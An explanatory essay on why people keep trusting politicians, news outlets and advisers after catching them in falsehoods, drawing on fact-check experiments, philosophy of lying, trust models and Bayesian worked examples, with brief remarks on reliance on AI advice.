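# Why audiences keep trusting sources with known records of dishonesty, and what this means for AI

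## What it means to keep trusting a dishonest source

People often keep supporting, believing or consulting a source after learning that it has misstated facts. The source may be a politician, a news outlet, a financial adviser or an AI system. Political psychologists have studied this mainly in voters, and computer scientists have more recently studied a version of it in people who take advice from software. Their findings are hard to compare without first defining "trust", because people use the word for several things that can occur separately.

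In March 2017 President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that Barack Obama had wiretapped Trump Tower. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told a congressional committee that he had no information to support this. For *Donald Trump voters*, Daniel Dale interviewed 25 of Trump's supporters in two Ohio cities that week. One of them, an unemployed former construction worker named James Cassidy, said he had known from the start that the claim was false but was glad Trump had made it. "He makes them uncomfortable," Cassidy said of Trump and the Washington elite, "which makes me happy." Only one of the 25 criticized Trump over the story. The interviews show that some people hold Cassidy's attitude, but the sample was too small and unscientific to show how common it is.

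### Four senses of "still trusts"

Cassidy rejected the wiretapping claim and did not say whether he would believe the next one, but he clearly liked what Trump was doing. Robert Duffy, a retired trucking-company owner whom Dale met in a Walmart, trusted Trump in a different way. He thought the claim must be true because Trump would not have risked his reputation on a falsehood. A pollster who asked only about voting would probably have recorded the same answer from both men.

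Continuing to trust a source can mean believing its next claim, acting on its advice, liking it, or supporting it with a vote, a subscription or continued use. Researchers measure each of these differently.

Researchers measure belief by asking people for a rating. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, showed Americans four false and four true statements that Trump had made on the campaign trail, and asked them to rate each from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Some participants saw Trump's name on the statements and others did not. The difference between the two groups' ratings is a fair measure of how much the name adds to or takes away from belief. A rating that people give after a correction shows only whether they still believe that one claim, not whether they will believe the same politician in the future. The form of the question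 matters even for a single claim. Corrected falsehoods often influence the inferences people draw more than their belief ratings, according to *Would I lie to you?*, a study of political misinformation in Britain.

Researchers can observe advice-taking because it is a behaviour. In the usual set-up, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this set-up to earlier work on human advisers. Counting how often the judge's answer matches the advice overstates the adviser's influence, since the judge may already have thought the same. Many studies therefore collect one answer before the advice and another after it. For example, someone who guesses 100, hears an adviser say 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway towards the advice.

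Researchers usually measure liking on a separate scale. Swire and colleagues used a "feeling thermometer", on which people rated a politician from 0 to 100 degrees, with anything above 50 counting as warm. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, used a five-point scale from "very unfavorable" to "very favorable". Both teams measured support by asking about voting.

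Trust is the attitude of expecting a source to be right and well-meaning. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting a source's claim or acting on its advice, whether or not one professes to trust it. Support means backing a source by voting for it, buying from it or continuing to use it, and the word is sometimes used loosely to include liking it. People can support a source without believing anything it says.

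A result on one of these measures does not determine the results on the others. Among Trump's Republican supporters, Swire and colleagues found no reliable link between how much belief in his false claims fell after correction and any change in feelings toward him or voting intentions. *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar* (Swire-Thompson, Ecker and colleagues, 2019) found that feelings toward politicians of either party barely changed. In their summary of the literature, Coppock et al. (2023) call the effects of fact-checks on attitudes toward the politician "minuscule at best".

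Part of the reason is that a belief rating concerns one claim, while a vote is a choice between candidates based on everything the voter cares about. Mother Jones' *Even Trump's Biggest Supporters Think He Lies* (2024) describes a New Hampshire supporter, Greg, who conceded that Trump "got that wrong" about who could vote in the state's Republican primary. Greg backed him because of border security and the economy, and a mistake about primary rules is irrelevant to both.

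Attitude and behaviour can also differ when people judge advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly without ever having assessed its advice. People can also accept information while thinking less of the article that contains it. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, Trump supporters who read an article with a fact-check about crime moved their beliefs towards the fact-check, but they rated the article as less accurate and less fair than did Trump supporters who read it without the fact-check.

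### Lies, misleading truths, errors and indifference

Calling a source dishonest is a claim about its state of mind, and false statements can come from several states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a person lies by telling someone something they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. In an example from Stokke and Fallis's *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (2025), Ben invites Jerry to dinner, but Jerry would rather stay in and watch television, so he says that he is dining with his mother.

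A person can mislead by telling the truth. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied under the traditional definition, although some philosophers would define lying broadly enough to include her answer.

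An error is a false statement that the speaker believes. A leader who sincerely but wrongly says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a further case, which he called bullshit, in which a speaker does not care whether what they say is true. His example was a Fourth of July orator who talks about the divinely guided Founding Fathers to look like a patriot, without caring whether the history is accurate. Someone indifferent to the truth can also lie. Stokke and Fallis imagine the orator telling the story of George Washington and the cherry tree after her research has convinced her it never happened. She is then lying, but she would have told the story for the same reason if she had believed it.

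Dishonesty here includes lying, misleading and indifference to the truth, but not error. Statements that nobody is meant to believe are harder to classify. If Trump did not expect people like Cassidy to believe the wiretapping claim, he was not lying to them under the traditional definition, though many philosophers still count bald-faced falsehoods as lies.

An audience usually cannot sort statements into these categories, because they depend on what the speaker believed and wanted. The audience has only the words and perhaps, later, evidence that the words were false. Whether a statement is false is also a poor guide to whether the speaker lied. Mary's answer would pass a fact-check. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He is lying, because he believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the statement turns out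 to be true.

Professional fact-checkers have much the same trouble. Angie Drobnic Holan, then editor of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, explained in *Why PolitiFact doesn't use the word 'lie' — except once a year* (2018) that her staff can establish that a claim is wrong but seldom what the speaker knew. Glenn Kessler of The Washington Post told the journalism site Poynter (2017), "I can't get into someone's head." Repetition is some evidence that a speaker knows a claim is false. The New York Times was willing to use the word "lie" for Trump's claims of mass voter fraud because he had made them before. But a speaker can also repeat a falsehood because he believes it, and Holan thought that Trump sometimes did seem convinced of things that were untrue.

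The Ohio voters filled this gap in different ways. Cassidy thought Trump had made up the claim in his tweets. Mark Hittle, a retired Air Force employee, said that Trump had "believed, truthfully, in his heart" that someone was out to get him, which makes the claim at worst an exaggerated error. Anthony Skaggs, an engineer, said Trump was embellishing for dramatic effect. Wes Grumme, a farmer, called it a joke and said, "I don't think any less of him because of it." Grumme also said he supported Trump because the president tells the truth, which seems inconsistent only if we assume he considered the tweets lies.

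### Ability, benevolence and integrity

How much a falsehood damages trust depends partly on which quality of the source it calls into question. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which researchers still use, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that it will do something important to the truster. This willingness does not depend on being able to monitor the other party. Trust in this sense is slightly stronger than expectation alone, because it includes a readiness to take a risk. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. This can look like trust, but the employee doesn't need to trust his colleague because he isn't taking a risk.

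Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to three perceived qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a gifted analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important client. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. They note that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar trio of intelligence, goodwill and character.

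Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, so trust can survive the loss of one. Mayer and colleagues describe a highly able manager who shows little integrity in dealing with others but has become attached to one employee and repeatedly looks after her, even at others' expense. He has always treated her well, which gives her a reason to trust him, but she may also wonder how long it will be before he betrays her too. Mayer and colleagues leave open whether she will trust him, and say it depends partly on how trusting she is by temperament.

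Cassidy's position resembles hers. He did not believe the wiretapping claim, but he thought Trump was making life hard for the right people. In the model's terms, he doubted Trump's integrity but was firmly confident in his benevolence. Another reading is possible, because the model defines integrity by the principles the trusting person accepts. A voter who ranks fighting Washington above literal accuracy may see no lapse in integrity.

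Mayer and colleagues also expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when there is little evidence of benevolence, and benevolence to matter more as the relationship develops. If that is right, the same lie should damage a newcomer's trust in a politician more than that of a follower of ten years. However, these proposals were theoretical and concerned two people who deal with each other in an organization. Most voters have never met the president. Their definition of trust also assumes that people perceive the trusted party as acting with a will of its own, which fits software poorly.

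### When following a source is a mistake

Continuing to trust a dishonest source may or may not be unwise, because a source's honesty doesn't determine whether it is right. To judge this for advice, researchers compare whether people followed the advice with whether it was correct.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Calibrated reliance | Under-reliance |
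| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Calibrated reliance |

Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls appropriate reliance, means following a source when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more strictly, as giving up a correct first answer to follow wrong advice.

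People can get good results from a source even when their trust in it is poorly calibrated. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 questions out of 100 and a client accepts every answer. The client is also right 90 percent of the time, but has over-relied on the adviser in all 10 cases where the advice was wrong. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about accurate AI systems, whose users may be complying with the advice rather than judging it. Blanket distrust leads to the opposite error, rejecting advice that is right. In the study by Swire and colleagues, Democrats believed Trump's true statements less when his name was on them, a step towards under-reliance.

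The table covers claims and advice, not affection or votes. Duffy, who believed the wiretap claim because Trump had made it, over-relied. Cassidy did not, whatever one thinks of his politics.

### Candidate explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations for why trust, in one or another of these senses, survives a record of dishonesty, and more than one may apply to the same person.

- A few known falsehoods may say little about the next claim, so that keeping some trust is a reasonable inference.
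- People may handle evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want, conceding the fact while protecting their allegiance.
- Supporters may take a falsehood as a sign of sincerity or of loyalty to their side.
- Apparent competence and confidence may stand in for honesty when people decide whom to follow.
- A claim may go on shaping what people think even when they know that its source is unreliable.

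## How much a record of dishonesty should count

A listener who keeps some trust in a source after catching it in a falsehood may be reasoning well. How much trust to keep depends on what the listener already knew about the source, how sure they are that the statement was false, and how often they think good sources get things wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, combines these into a number. Experiments can test whether partisans actually reason this way.

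### Updating on a claim and its source together

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a social media user, Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism. Anna isn't certain about the claim or the acquaintance, and has to revise her opinion of both at once. She thinks the claim is false, so it is reasonable for her to think less of the acquaintance. But the endorsement is also some evidence for the claim, so she should believe it a little more, and even more so if she used to think highly of the acquaintance.

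For a worked example, suppose that a source is either reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, or unreliable, meaning right 50% of the time. The listener thinks these equally likely. The source then answers a yes-or-no question by asserting some claim, which the listener had thought true with probability *h*. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and the source gets it right, or if it is false and the source gets it wrong. The chance of this is

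0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*).

An unreliable source asserts the claim half the time, whatever the truth. Bayes' rule compares how well each possibility predicted what happened. Since the two kinds of source were equally likely to begin with, the listener's new confidence that the source is reliable is

[0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*)] ÷ [0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*) + 0.5].

Listener A thought the claim 90% likely and listener B thought it 10% likely.

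| | Listener A | Listener B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim beforehand | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that a reliable source would assert it | 82% | 18% |
| Chance that an unreliable source would assert it | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence that the source is reliable, after hearing it | 62% | 26% |
| Belief in the claim, after hearing it | 95% | 21% |
| Confidence that the source is reliable, if the claim proves false | 17% | 17% |

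The same assumptions determine how much each listener now believes the claim. Before the source spoke, both expected it to be right 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%. Its assertion is therefore 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises A's odds that the claim is true from 9:1 to 21:1. B, like Anna, now trusts the source less but believes the claim more.

Both listeners followed the rule exactly. They started with the same opinion of the source and heard the same words, but A now thinks the source is probably reliable and B thinks it probably isn't.

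If the claim then turns out to be false beyond doubt, it no longer matters how likely each listener used to think it was. A reliable source would have asserted this falsehood 10% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, so both listeners' confidence that the source is reliable ends up at 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%.

Political claims seldom get a verdict that everyone accepts. More often a fact-checker calls a claim false, and listeners have to judge the fact-checker as another source. Suppose both listeners regard the fact-checker as they first regarded the source, as equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time. When the fact-checker rejects the claim, A loses far more confidence in the fact-checker than in the source. A's confidence in the fact-checker drops from 50% to 21%, while A's confidence in the source slips from 62% to 60%. B's confidence in the source falls to 21%,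 and B's confidence in the fact-checker rises to 60%.

The gap widens as the source makes more claims. If it makes five unrelated claims, each of which A thinks 90% likely and B 10% likely, and nobody establishes whether any of them is true, A becomes 92% confident that the source is reliable, while B's confidence falls below 1%. Sensible people can therefore hold opposite opinions of the same liar until they have a verdict on its claims that they both accept.

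Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that Bayesian reasoners can move apart in their opinions of a claim merely because they started with different views of their sources. For example, Ann and Bob might both start out undecided about a claim that the Herald affirms and the Tribune denies. Ann thinks the Herald is right 90% of the time and the Tribune 60%, and Bob thinks the reverse. After reading both papers, Ann is 86% sure that the claim is true and Bob is 86% sure that it is false.

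Ordinary people revise their opinion of a source in roughly this way when the task is simple and not political. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants at first thought less of a source that affirmed an unlikely claim.

### How far one proven falsehood should lower trust

The 17% figure assumes even starting odds. In the example, unreliable sources say false things five times as often as reliable ones, so each proven falsehood divides the odds that the source is reliable by five. Each proven truth multiplies them by 1.8, which is 90 divided by 50, so it takes about three proven truths to make up for one proven falsehood. Someone who starts from even odds and finds ten of a source's claims true should be over 99% confident that the source is reliable. If the eleventh is false, that confidence should fall only to about 98.6%.

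The drop is larger for a listener who thinks that good sources hardly ever make mistakes. Merdes and colleagues compare two well-known models that differ on this. In the model of the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one answers at random, so a single proven falsehood shows that the source is unreliable. In the philosopher Erik Olsson's model, a source can have any accuracy from 0 to 100%, and the listener spreads their confidence over that range. Merdes and colleagues mostly start their simulated listeners with a spread that averages about 67%. One proven falsehood then lowers the expected accuracy to 50%, and a proven truth after that raises it to 60%.

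A deliberate lie is stronger evidence against a source's honesty than a mistake is. A reliable source may be wrong 10% of the time without ever lying. If a listener somehow had proof of a deliberate lie, that would rule out that the source never lies, however long its good record. But the proof would settle only the source's integrity, not how often its statements are true. Someone who lies in one statement out of fifty and gets the rest right is a liar, but their next statement is still 98% likely to be true, other things being equal.

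### When relying on a known liar is reasonable

A known liar may well be accurate on the question at hand, which is what a listener needs from a source when deciding what to believe. The simplest case is a liar who is still right more often than the listener. Suppose Carol is 60% confident that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and a source that gets 75% of such questions right says no. She should now think that "no" is 67% likely. If she had started out 80% confident, she should have kept her answer but lowered her confidence to 57%. In general, she should switch when the source's accuracy is higher than her own confidence, provided that its errors are unrelated to hers.

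An overall accuracy figure can mislead, because many liars lie only about some subjects. A used-car dealer may be honest about car maintenance but dishonest about the cars he is selling. If he is right on 95% of 90 questions about maintenance and 40% of 10 questions about those cars, his overall accuracy is about 90%, which would badly mislead someone about to buy a car from him.

Some of a source's statements deserve belief even on a subject it has a motive to lie about. Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, analyses advisers who may be biased towards one answer, such as a financial adviser who may be trying to get rid of surplus stock. In the simplest version of the model, a biased adviser always recommends buying and an honest one reports what they know. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased, honest advisers' information is right 90% of the time, and the investment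 is equally likely to be good or bad. A recommendation to buy raises the chance that the investment is good from 50% to only 63%. A warning not to buy lowers it to 10%, because only an honest adviser would give one.

A source can even be useful because it lies so consistently. On yes-or-no questions, someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, since the listener can believe the opposite of whatever they say. Likewise, 10% accuracy is as useful as 90%. The least useful accuracy is 50%, where the answers have no connection with the truth. Merdes and colleagues mention an instrument with a mixed-up scale, which reads hot when it is cold but is still useful to anyone who knows about the mistake.

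Human liars are rarely so easy to learn from. When a question has more than two possible answers, knowing that one is a lie still leaves at least two. If a thief lies about which of ten boxes holds the money, the listener can rule out only one box. A liar may also guess that the listener will reverse what they say. In the Chinese novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the strategist Zhuge Liang has fires lit along the road where his side is waiting in ambush. The fleeing warlord Cao Cao decides the smoke is a trick to scare him away, takes that road and runs into the ambush.

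To infer the truth by reversing what a liar says, people also have to find out that the source is consistently wrong, which is hard if they cannot check its answers. Experimenters have tested this kind of reversal with an AI adviser that is always wrong.

### Reputation as a reason to tell the truth

A dishonest source may tell the truth because lying would reduce its influence later. Robert Duffy reasoned this way when he said Trump would not have risked his reputation on a false story about wiretapping. Economists have identified some conditions under which this argument holds.

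In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Even an enemy therefore has a reason to provide such information for a while, and later to use the resulting reputation to deceive.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a similar case, closely based on a model by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board, perhaps of a trade union club, has to appoint a chairman for each of five terms. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board per term. A more effective rival is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the rival shares its aims, so if there were only one term, it should choose the dull candidate.

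The calculation changes over five terms because the rival wants the job even more than his own policy. If he does not share the board's aims, his best plan is to follow the board's policy for three terms, toss a coin to decide whether to follow it in the fourth, and follow his own in the fifth. The board benefits from appointing him for the first four terms, even though it thinks he is probably an impostor.

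His good behaviour in the first three terms should not improve the board's opinion of him, because both kinds of candidate would have behaved the same way. The chance that he is sincere is still one in three. Only the fourth term is informative, and if he behaves well then, the chance rises to one in two. A clean record is weak evidence of honesty when a dishonest source would have kept its record clean too. It can still be sensible to rely on such a source while it will need to be trusted for a long time, but it is risky once that time is short. Duffy's argument works best for a politician who needs to be believed next year by people who would punish a falsehood.

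In the five-term example, one act of disloyalty fully exposes the rival. The economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque studied a version of Sobel's game in which advisers have imperfect information, so even honest advisers can make mistakes. This helps liars, because a listener who discovers a falsehood cannot be sure that it was a lie. In both Sobel's version and theirs, Morris explains, a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

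Morris adds that a well-meaning adviser may also lie. He imagines a social scientist who fully shares the policy maker's aims and is not racist, but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. A racist would also advise against it, so if she gives her real opinion, the policy maker will become more suspicious of her and discount her later advice on other subjects. If she cares enough about those subjects, she will recommend affirmative action against her own judgement so that she can still help him with them. When this pressure is strong enough, the policy maker learns nothing from her recommendation.

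A listener who scrutinises every statement for signs of bad motives may lead honest advisers to say what is safe. The scrutiny also restrains biased advisers and helps expose them. Morris shows that either the harm or the benefit can be greater, so a listener would sometimes do better to promise not to hold an adviser's early statements against her.

### Judging a source by whether it agrees with you

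Listener A came to trust the source more because it said what A already believed. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argued that this effect gives a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy a reason to slant its reports towards what its readers believe, even if it has no political aims and the slant leaves everyone worse off. They predicted less slant where readers later get independent evidence of the truth, and argued that competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce it.

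Whether a newspaper gains trust by telling the truth depends partly on whether later evidence confirms it. Suppose, using the numbers from the worked example, that a newspaper discovers a claim is false, but its readers are all like A and think the claim is 90% likely to be true. If the truth never comes out, readers end up 62% confident in the paper if it prints the claim and 26% confident if it denies it. If the truth does come out, they end up 17% confident if it printed the claim and 64% confident if it denied it. An editor who cared only about readers' average confidence would deny the claim only if the chance of the truth coming out were above about 43%. These readers naively ignore the editor's motives. Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model take those motives into account, but newspapers still slant their reports.

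*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) presents a model in which people learn how accurate a source is by comparing its reports with their own reasoning or direct experience. Small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in whom people trust, and can make them overconfident in their own judgement. Disagreements can be about as large among people who see diverse sources as among people who see only sources from their own side.

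A much simpler case than theirs shows how this could happen. Jane's hunches about politics are right 55% of the time. She reads one newspaper that is always right, and a partisan one that is right half the time but shares some of her prejudices. The accurate paper agrees with her hunches 55% of the time and the partisan one 60%. Jane assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the papers' mistakes. Under that assumption, even a perfect newspaper couldn't agree with her 60% of the time unless her hunches were right at least 60% of the time, so she overestimates her own judgment. If she settles on 60%, she must also conclude that the partisan paper is perfect and that the accurate one is right only 75% of the time. She reaches these conclusions despite reading both papers throughout, and her only mistake is to assume that her errors are unrelated to theirs.

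Merdes and colleagues distinguish this way of judging sources from checking a source's past claims against known outcomes, the way manufacturers check pregnancy tests. To see how well the first method works alone, they simulated listeners who received ten reports about a claim from one source and never learned whether it was true. Some listeners revised their trust in the source after every report, using either the Olsson model or a step-by-step version of the Bovens–Hartmann model. Others kept their trust fixed at about two-thirds. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of the source's accuracy and how often claims of that kind were true.

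When the listeners started out undecided about the claim, those who revised their trust in the source ended up with beliefs hardly more accurate than those of listeners who never did. None of them could detect a consistent liar. Olsson's equations show why. Suppose a listener is undecided about a false claim and expects its source to be right 67% of the time. After the source asserts the claim three times, the listener is 90% sure that it is true and expects the source to be right 75% of the time, because each repetition agrees with a belief that the earlier assertions created. Updating step by step exaggerates the effect slightly, but an exact calculation from all three reports together still gives 80% and 73%.

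Knowing in advance how often such claims are true helped the Olsson listeners recognise liars, mainly when the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. It did less to improve their beliefs about the claims themselves. In those extreme cases, they relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the reports, and when the source was very accurate, they did worse than listeners without this knowledge.

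Most real audiences are better off than the simulated listeners because they learn the truth about some things. A claim that readers can check independently is much better evidence of whether a source is reliable than one they can only compare with their own opinions. In the worked example, a proven falsehood divides the odds that the source is reliable by five, even for a reader who had found the claim convincing.

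### Bounded distrust

Most readers have no accuracy figures for their newspapers. In *Bounded Distrust* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described an informal way to judge a source without them. He imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News seeing its live footage of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium on an airport television. The liberal will believe the footage, and should, because although Fox may be biased, it has never staged a shooting with actors. If Fox then shows a police press conference naming a Saudi immigrant as the suspect, the liberal should believe that too, even though the story suits Fox's politics.

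Alexander's explanation is that biased outlets follow unwritten rules. Some kinds of misleading coverage bring only complaints from people who complain anyway, while others would cause a scandal that might close the outlet. The rules don't depend on how much harm a falsehood does. He thinks Fox, like other media, helped spread the story that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, which did more damage than a report of one invented shooting would. As in the reputation models, a source tells the truth where lying would do it serious harm.

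Alexander's example for conservatives is a Washington Post article that presented Abraham Lincoln as an admirer of Karl Marx. Alexander found a rebuttal much more convincing, but noticed that the body of the article was mostly literally true. For example, it mentioned that Marx had written to Lincoln, but left out that presidents get thousands of letters and that there is no evidence Lincoln read these. A conservative who knows this might wonder whether to believe the same newspaper when it reports that the 2020 election was not rigged. Alexander thinks they should, because hardly anyone checked the Lincoln story, whereas every major institution examined the election, and specialists in election security said plainly that it was fair.

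He applies the same reasoning to experts. He thinks academics sometimes obstruct research whose results they dislike, and he cites misconduct charges against researchers in Sweden who found high rates of some crimes among immigrants. But he has not seen criminologists sign a flat statement that immigrants to Sweden commit no more crime than natives. Since experts seem reluctant to sign plain falsehoods, he treats it as real evidence when climate scientists jointly and explicitly state that humans are warming the planet.

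Alexander largely accepts the objection that few readers know where a source's limits lie. He describes a government that predicts a "good" harvest whenever it expects a bad one. Experienced citizens notice that the forecast wasn't "glorious", so they store food, while everyone else believes it and loses everything. When the government finally predicts a glorious harvest and means it, the people it misled before assume it is lying again. Alexander does not blame them. He calls reading the rules a hard skill, says people without it may be safer trusting nobody than trusting everybody, and admits that his confidence in his own skill could be misplaced.

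The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a reply called *On Bounded Distrust*, agrees with the core idea but calls the skill difficult and often "anti-inductive", meaning that patterns tend to stop working once people rely on them. If readers learn to believe any flat, specific statement from an outlet, a false statement of that kind becomes the most useful lie for the outlet to tell. Asking someone more experienced where the limits are does not solve this, because the reader must then decide whether to trust that person, who may be on the outlet's side.

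Alexander's main reply is that rejecting everything a dishonest outlet reports would be worse. If Fox were the only news source, people who did this could not establish even basic facts about the world. Readers also don't need to know an outlet's limits exactly, because some clues are public. They can ask whether a claim is stated outright or hedged, whether rivals have looked into it, and whether even the outlet's worst enemies accuse it of inventing this kind of thing. Readers can answer the last question without sympathizing with the outlet or knowing much about how newsrooms work.

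These clues are weakest when the stakes are unusually high, because that is when a source has enough to gain from lying to sacrifice its reputation. An outlet may never have faked a particular kind of story only because doing so has never been worth it. But high stakes usually attract more scrutiny too, which is why Alexander has more confidence in the Post's coverage of the 2020 election than in its story about Lincoln. His argument gives much less support to a claim that would greatly benefit the source if believed and that no rival can check.

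## Motivated reasoning, and why corrected beliefs leave support unchanged

The listeners in the worked examples wanted only to be right. Real supporters may also want their own side to look good, and many psychologists think this wish explains why a politician's falsehoods do so little damage to their support. In their account, people want to think well of the politicians and groups they identify with, and this affects how they handle evidence, including what they read and how hard they look for flaws in it. They therefore reject or explain away evidence that their own politician has lied, and go on supporting the politician.

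The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the general theory in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990). She distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion, which researchers now call a directional goal. Kunda argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that seems reasonable to them. A voter who wants to believe that her senator has never taken a bribe would find it hard to justify that belief after seeing a video of the senator pocketing the cash.

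Charles Taber and Milton Lodge tested the theory in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), using arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger, put more effort into rebutting the others, and mostly read their own side's arguments when given a choice.

Motivated reasoning can serve people's loyalties to one another as well as their policy preferences. The Cultural Cognition Project's *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)* argues that few ordinary people define themselves by an ideology. Their ties are to other people, and political labels only roughly indicate the values those people share. A Trump supporter might therefore defend him out of loyalty to friends and neighbours.

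In its simplest form, the theory predicts that supporters will keep believing a false claim after a fact-check. They might even believe it more strongly, which researchers call a backfire effect. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this in 2010 for some of the corrections they tested in mock news articles. One correction, about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, backfired among conservatives in 2005 but not when they repeated the test in 2006. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues and found no backfire on any.

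### Supporters usually accept the correction

The 2016 American election was a hard test for fact-checking because partisan feeling runs high during a campaign. In his speech to the Republican convention, Trump described a country suffering from rising crime. Nyhan and colleagues tested a fact-check of this claim on 1,203 people recruited by the polling firm Morning Consult and 2,983 from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. One group read an article about birdwatching, and another read a news article containing Trump's claims. Three more groups read the news article with a fact-check that cited federal statistics showing a long fall in violent crime. For two of these three groups, the article also included a rebuttal from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort.

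Everyone then used a five-point scale to rate how crime had changed over the previous ten years, with higher numbers meaning a bigger increase. Trump supporters in the Morning Consult sample averaged 4.17 if they had read only Trump's claims and 3.31 if they had also read the fact-check without a rebuttal. On Mechanical Turk, the fact-check lowered Trump supporters' ratings by 0.97 points and Clinton supporters' by 0.92.

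The second experiment took place on the night of the first debate between Trump and Clinton, before participants had much chance to see other fact-checks. The researchers asked 1,546 people recruited on Mechanical Turk to watch the debate. Afterwards, participants read Trump's statement that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half also read official figures showing that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. Reading these figures weakened the belief that unemployment had risen, by 0.54 points on another five-point scale among Trump supporters and by 0.34 among Clinton supporters. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

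Swire and colleagues found much the same with other statements, including Trump's claim that vaccines cause autism. Their first experiment had 1,776 participants, including 323 Republicans who supported Trump. Each correction was two or three sentences long and cited a non-partisan source. Belief in the false statements fell substantially in every political group, although some of it returned within a week.

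In a second experiment, with 960 Americans, the researchers attributed the same explanations to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan fact-checking website. Trump's supporters believed his false statements less after a correction, whichever source it was attributed to. The source made little difference, except perhaps to Republicans who did not support Trump. They seemed to find corrections from Republicans somewhat more convincing.

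Coppock, Gross and colleagues ran a much larger test in the last two months of the 2020 campaign (*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, 2022). Across eight experiments, 17,681 people rated 21 false claims then in circulation. Some saw nothing beforehand, some saw the original post, video or article, and some also saw a fact-check from PolitiFact. Seeing the false claim raised belief in it by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the fact-check then lowered that belief by 10.5 points. About two-thirds of the fact-checks' effect remained after one week, and half remained after more than two weeks.

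In surveys from around the 2020 and 2022 elections, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that Trump supporters who saw fact-checks changed their views even about election fraud, one of the most divisive claims in recent American politics.

All these studies gave people the correction, which rarely happens in ordinary life. In an experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews, free information corrected partisan errors, but some participants chose not to buy it when it cost as little as fifty cents. The simple version of motivated reasoning is therefore wrong about people who have just read a clear correction, but it may still describe how people choose what to read.

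### Support hardly moves

The same fact-checks had little effect on what supporters thought of Trump. In the crime experiment, his favorability among them did not change significantly in either sample. In the debate experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked again five days later and found no significant change in his favorability or in voting intentions. Supporters who had seen the fact-check were somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate.

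On Mechanical Turk, Trump supporters who read the crime fact-check rated him 0.21 points lower on a five-point scale than those who read only his claims. This difference was not statistically significant, with a margin of error running from a fall of nearly half a point to a very slight rise. The experiment rules out a collapse in support, but the fact-check may still have lowered it modestly.

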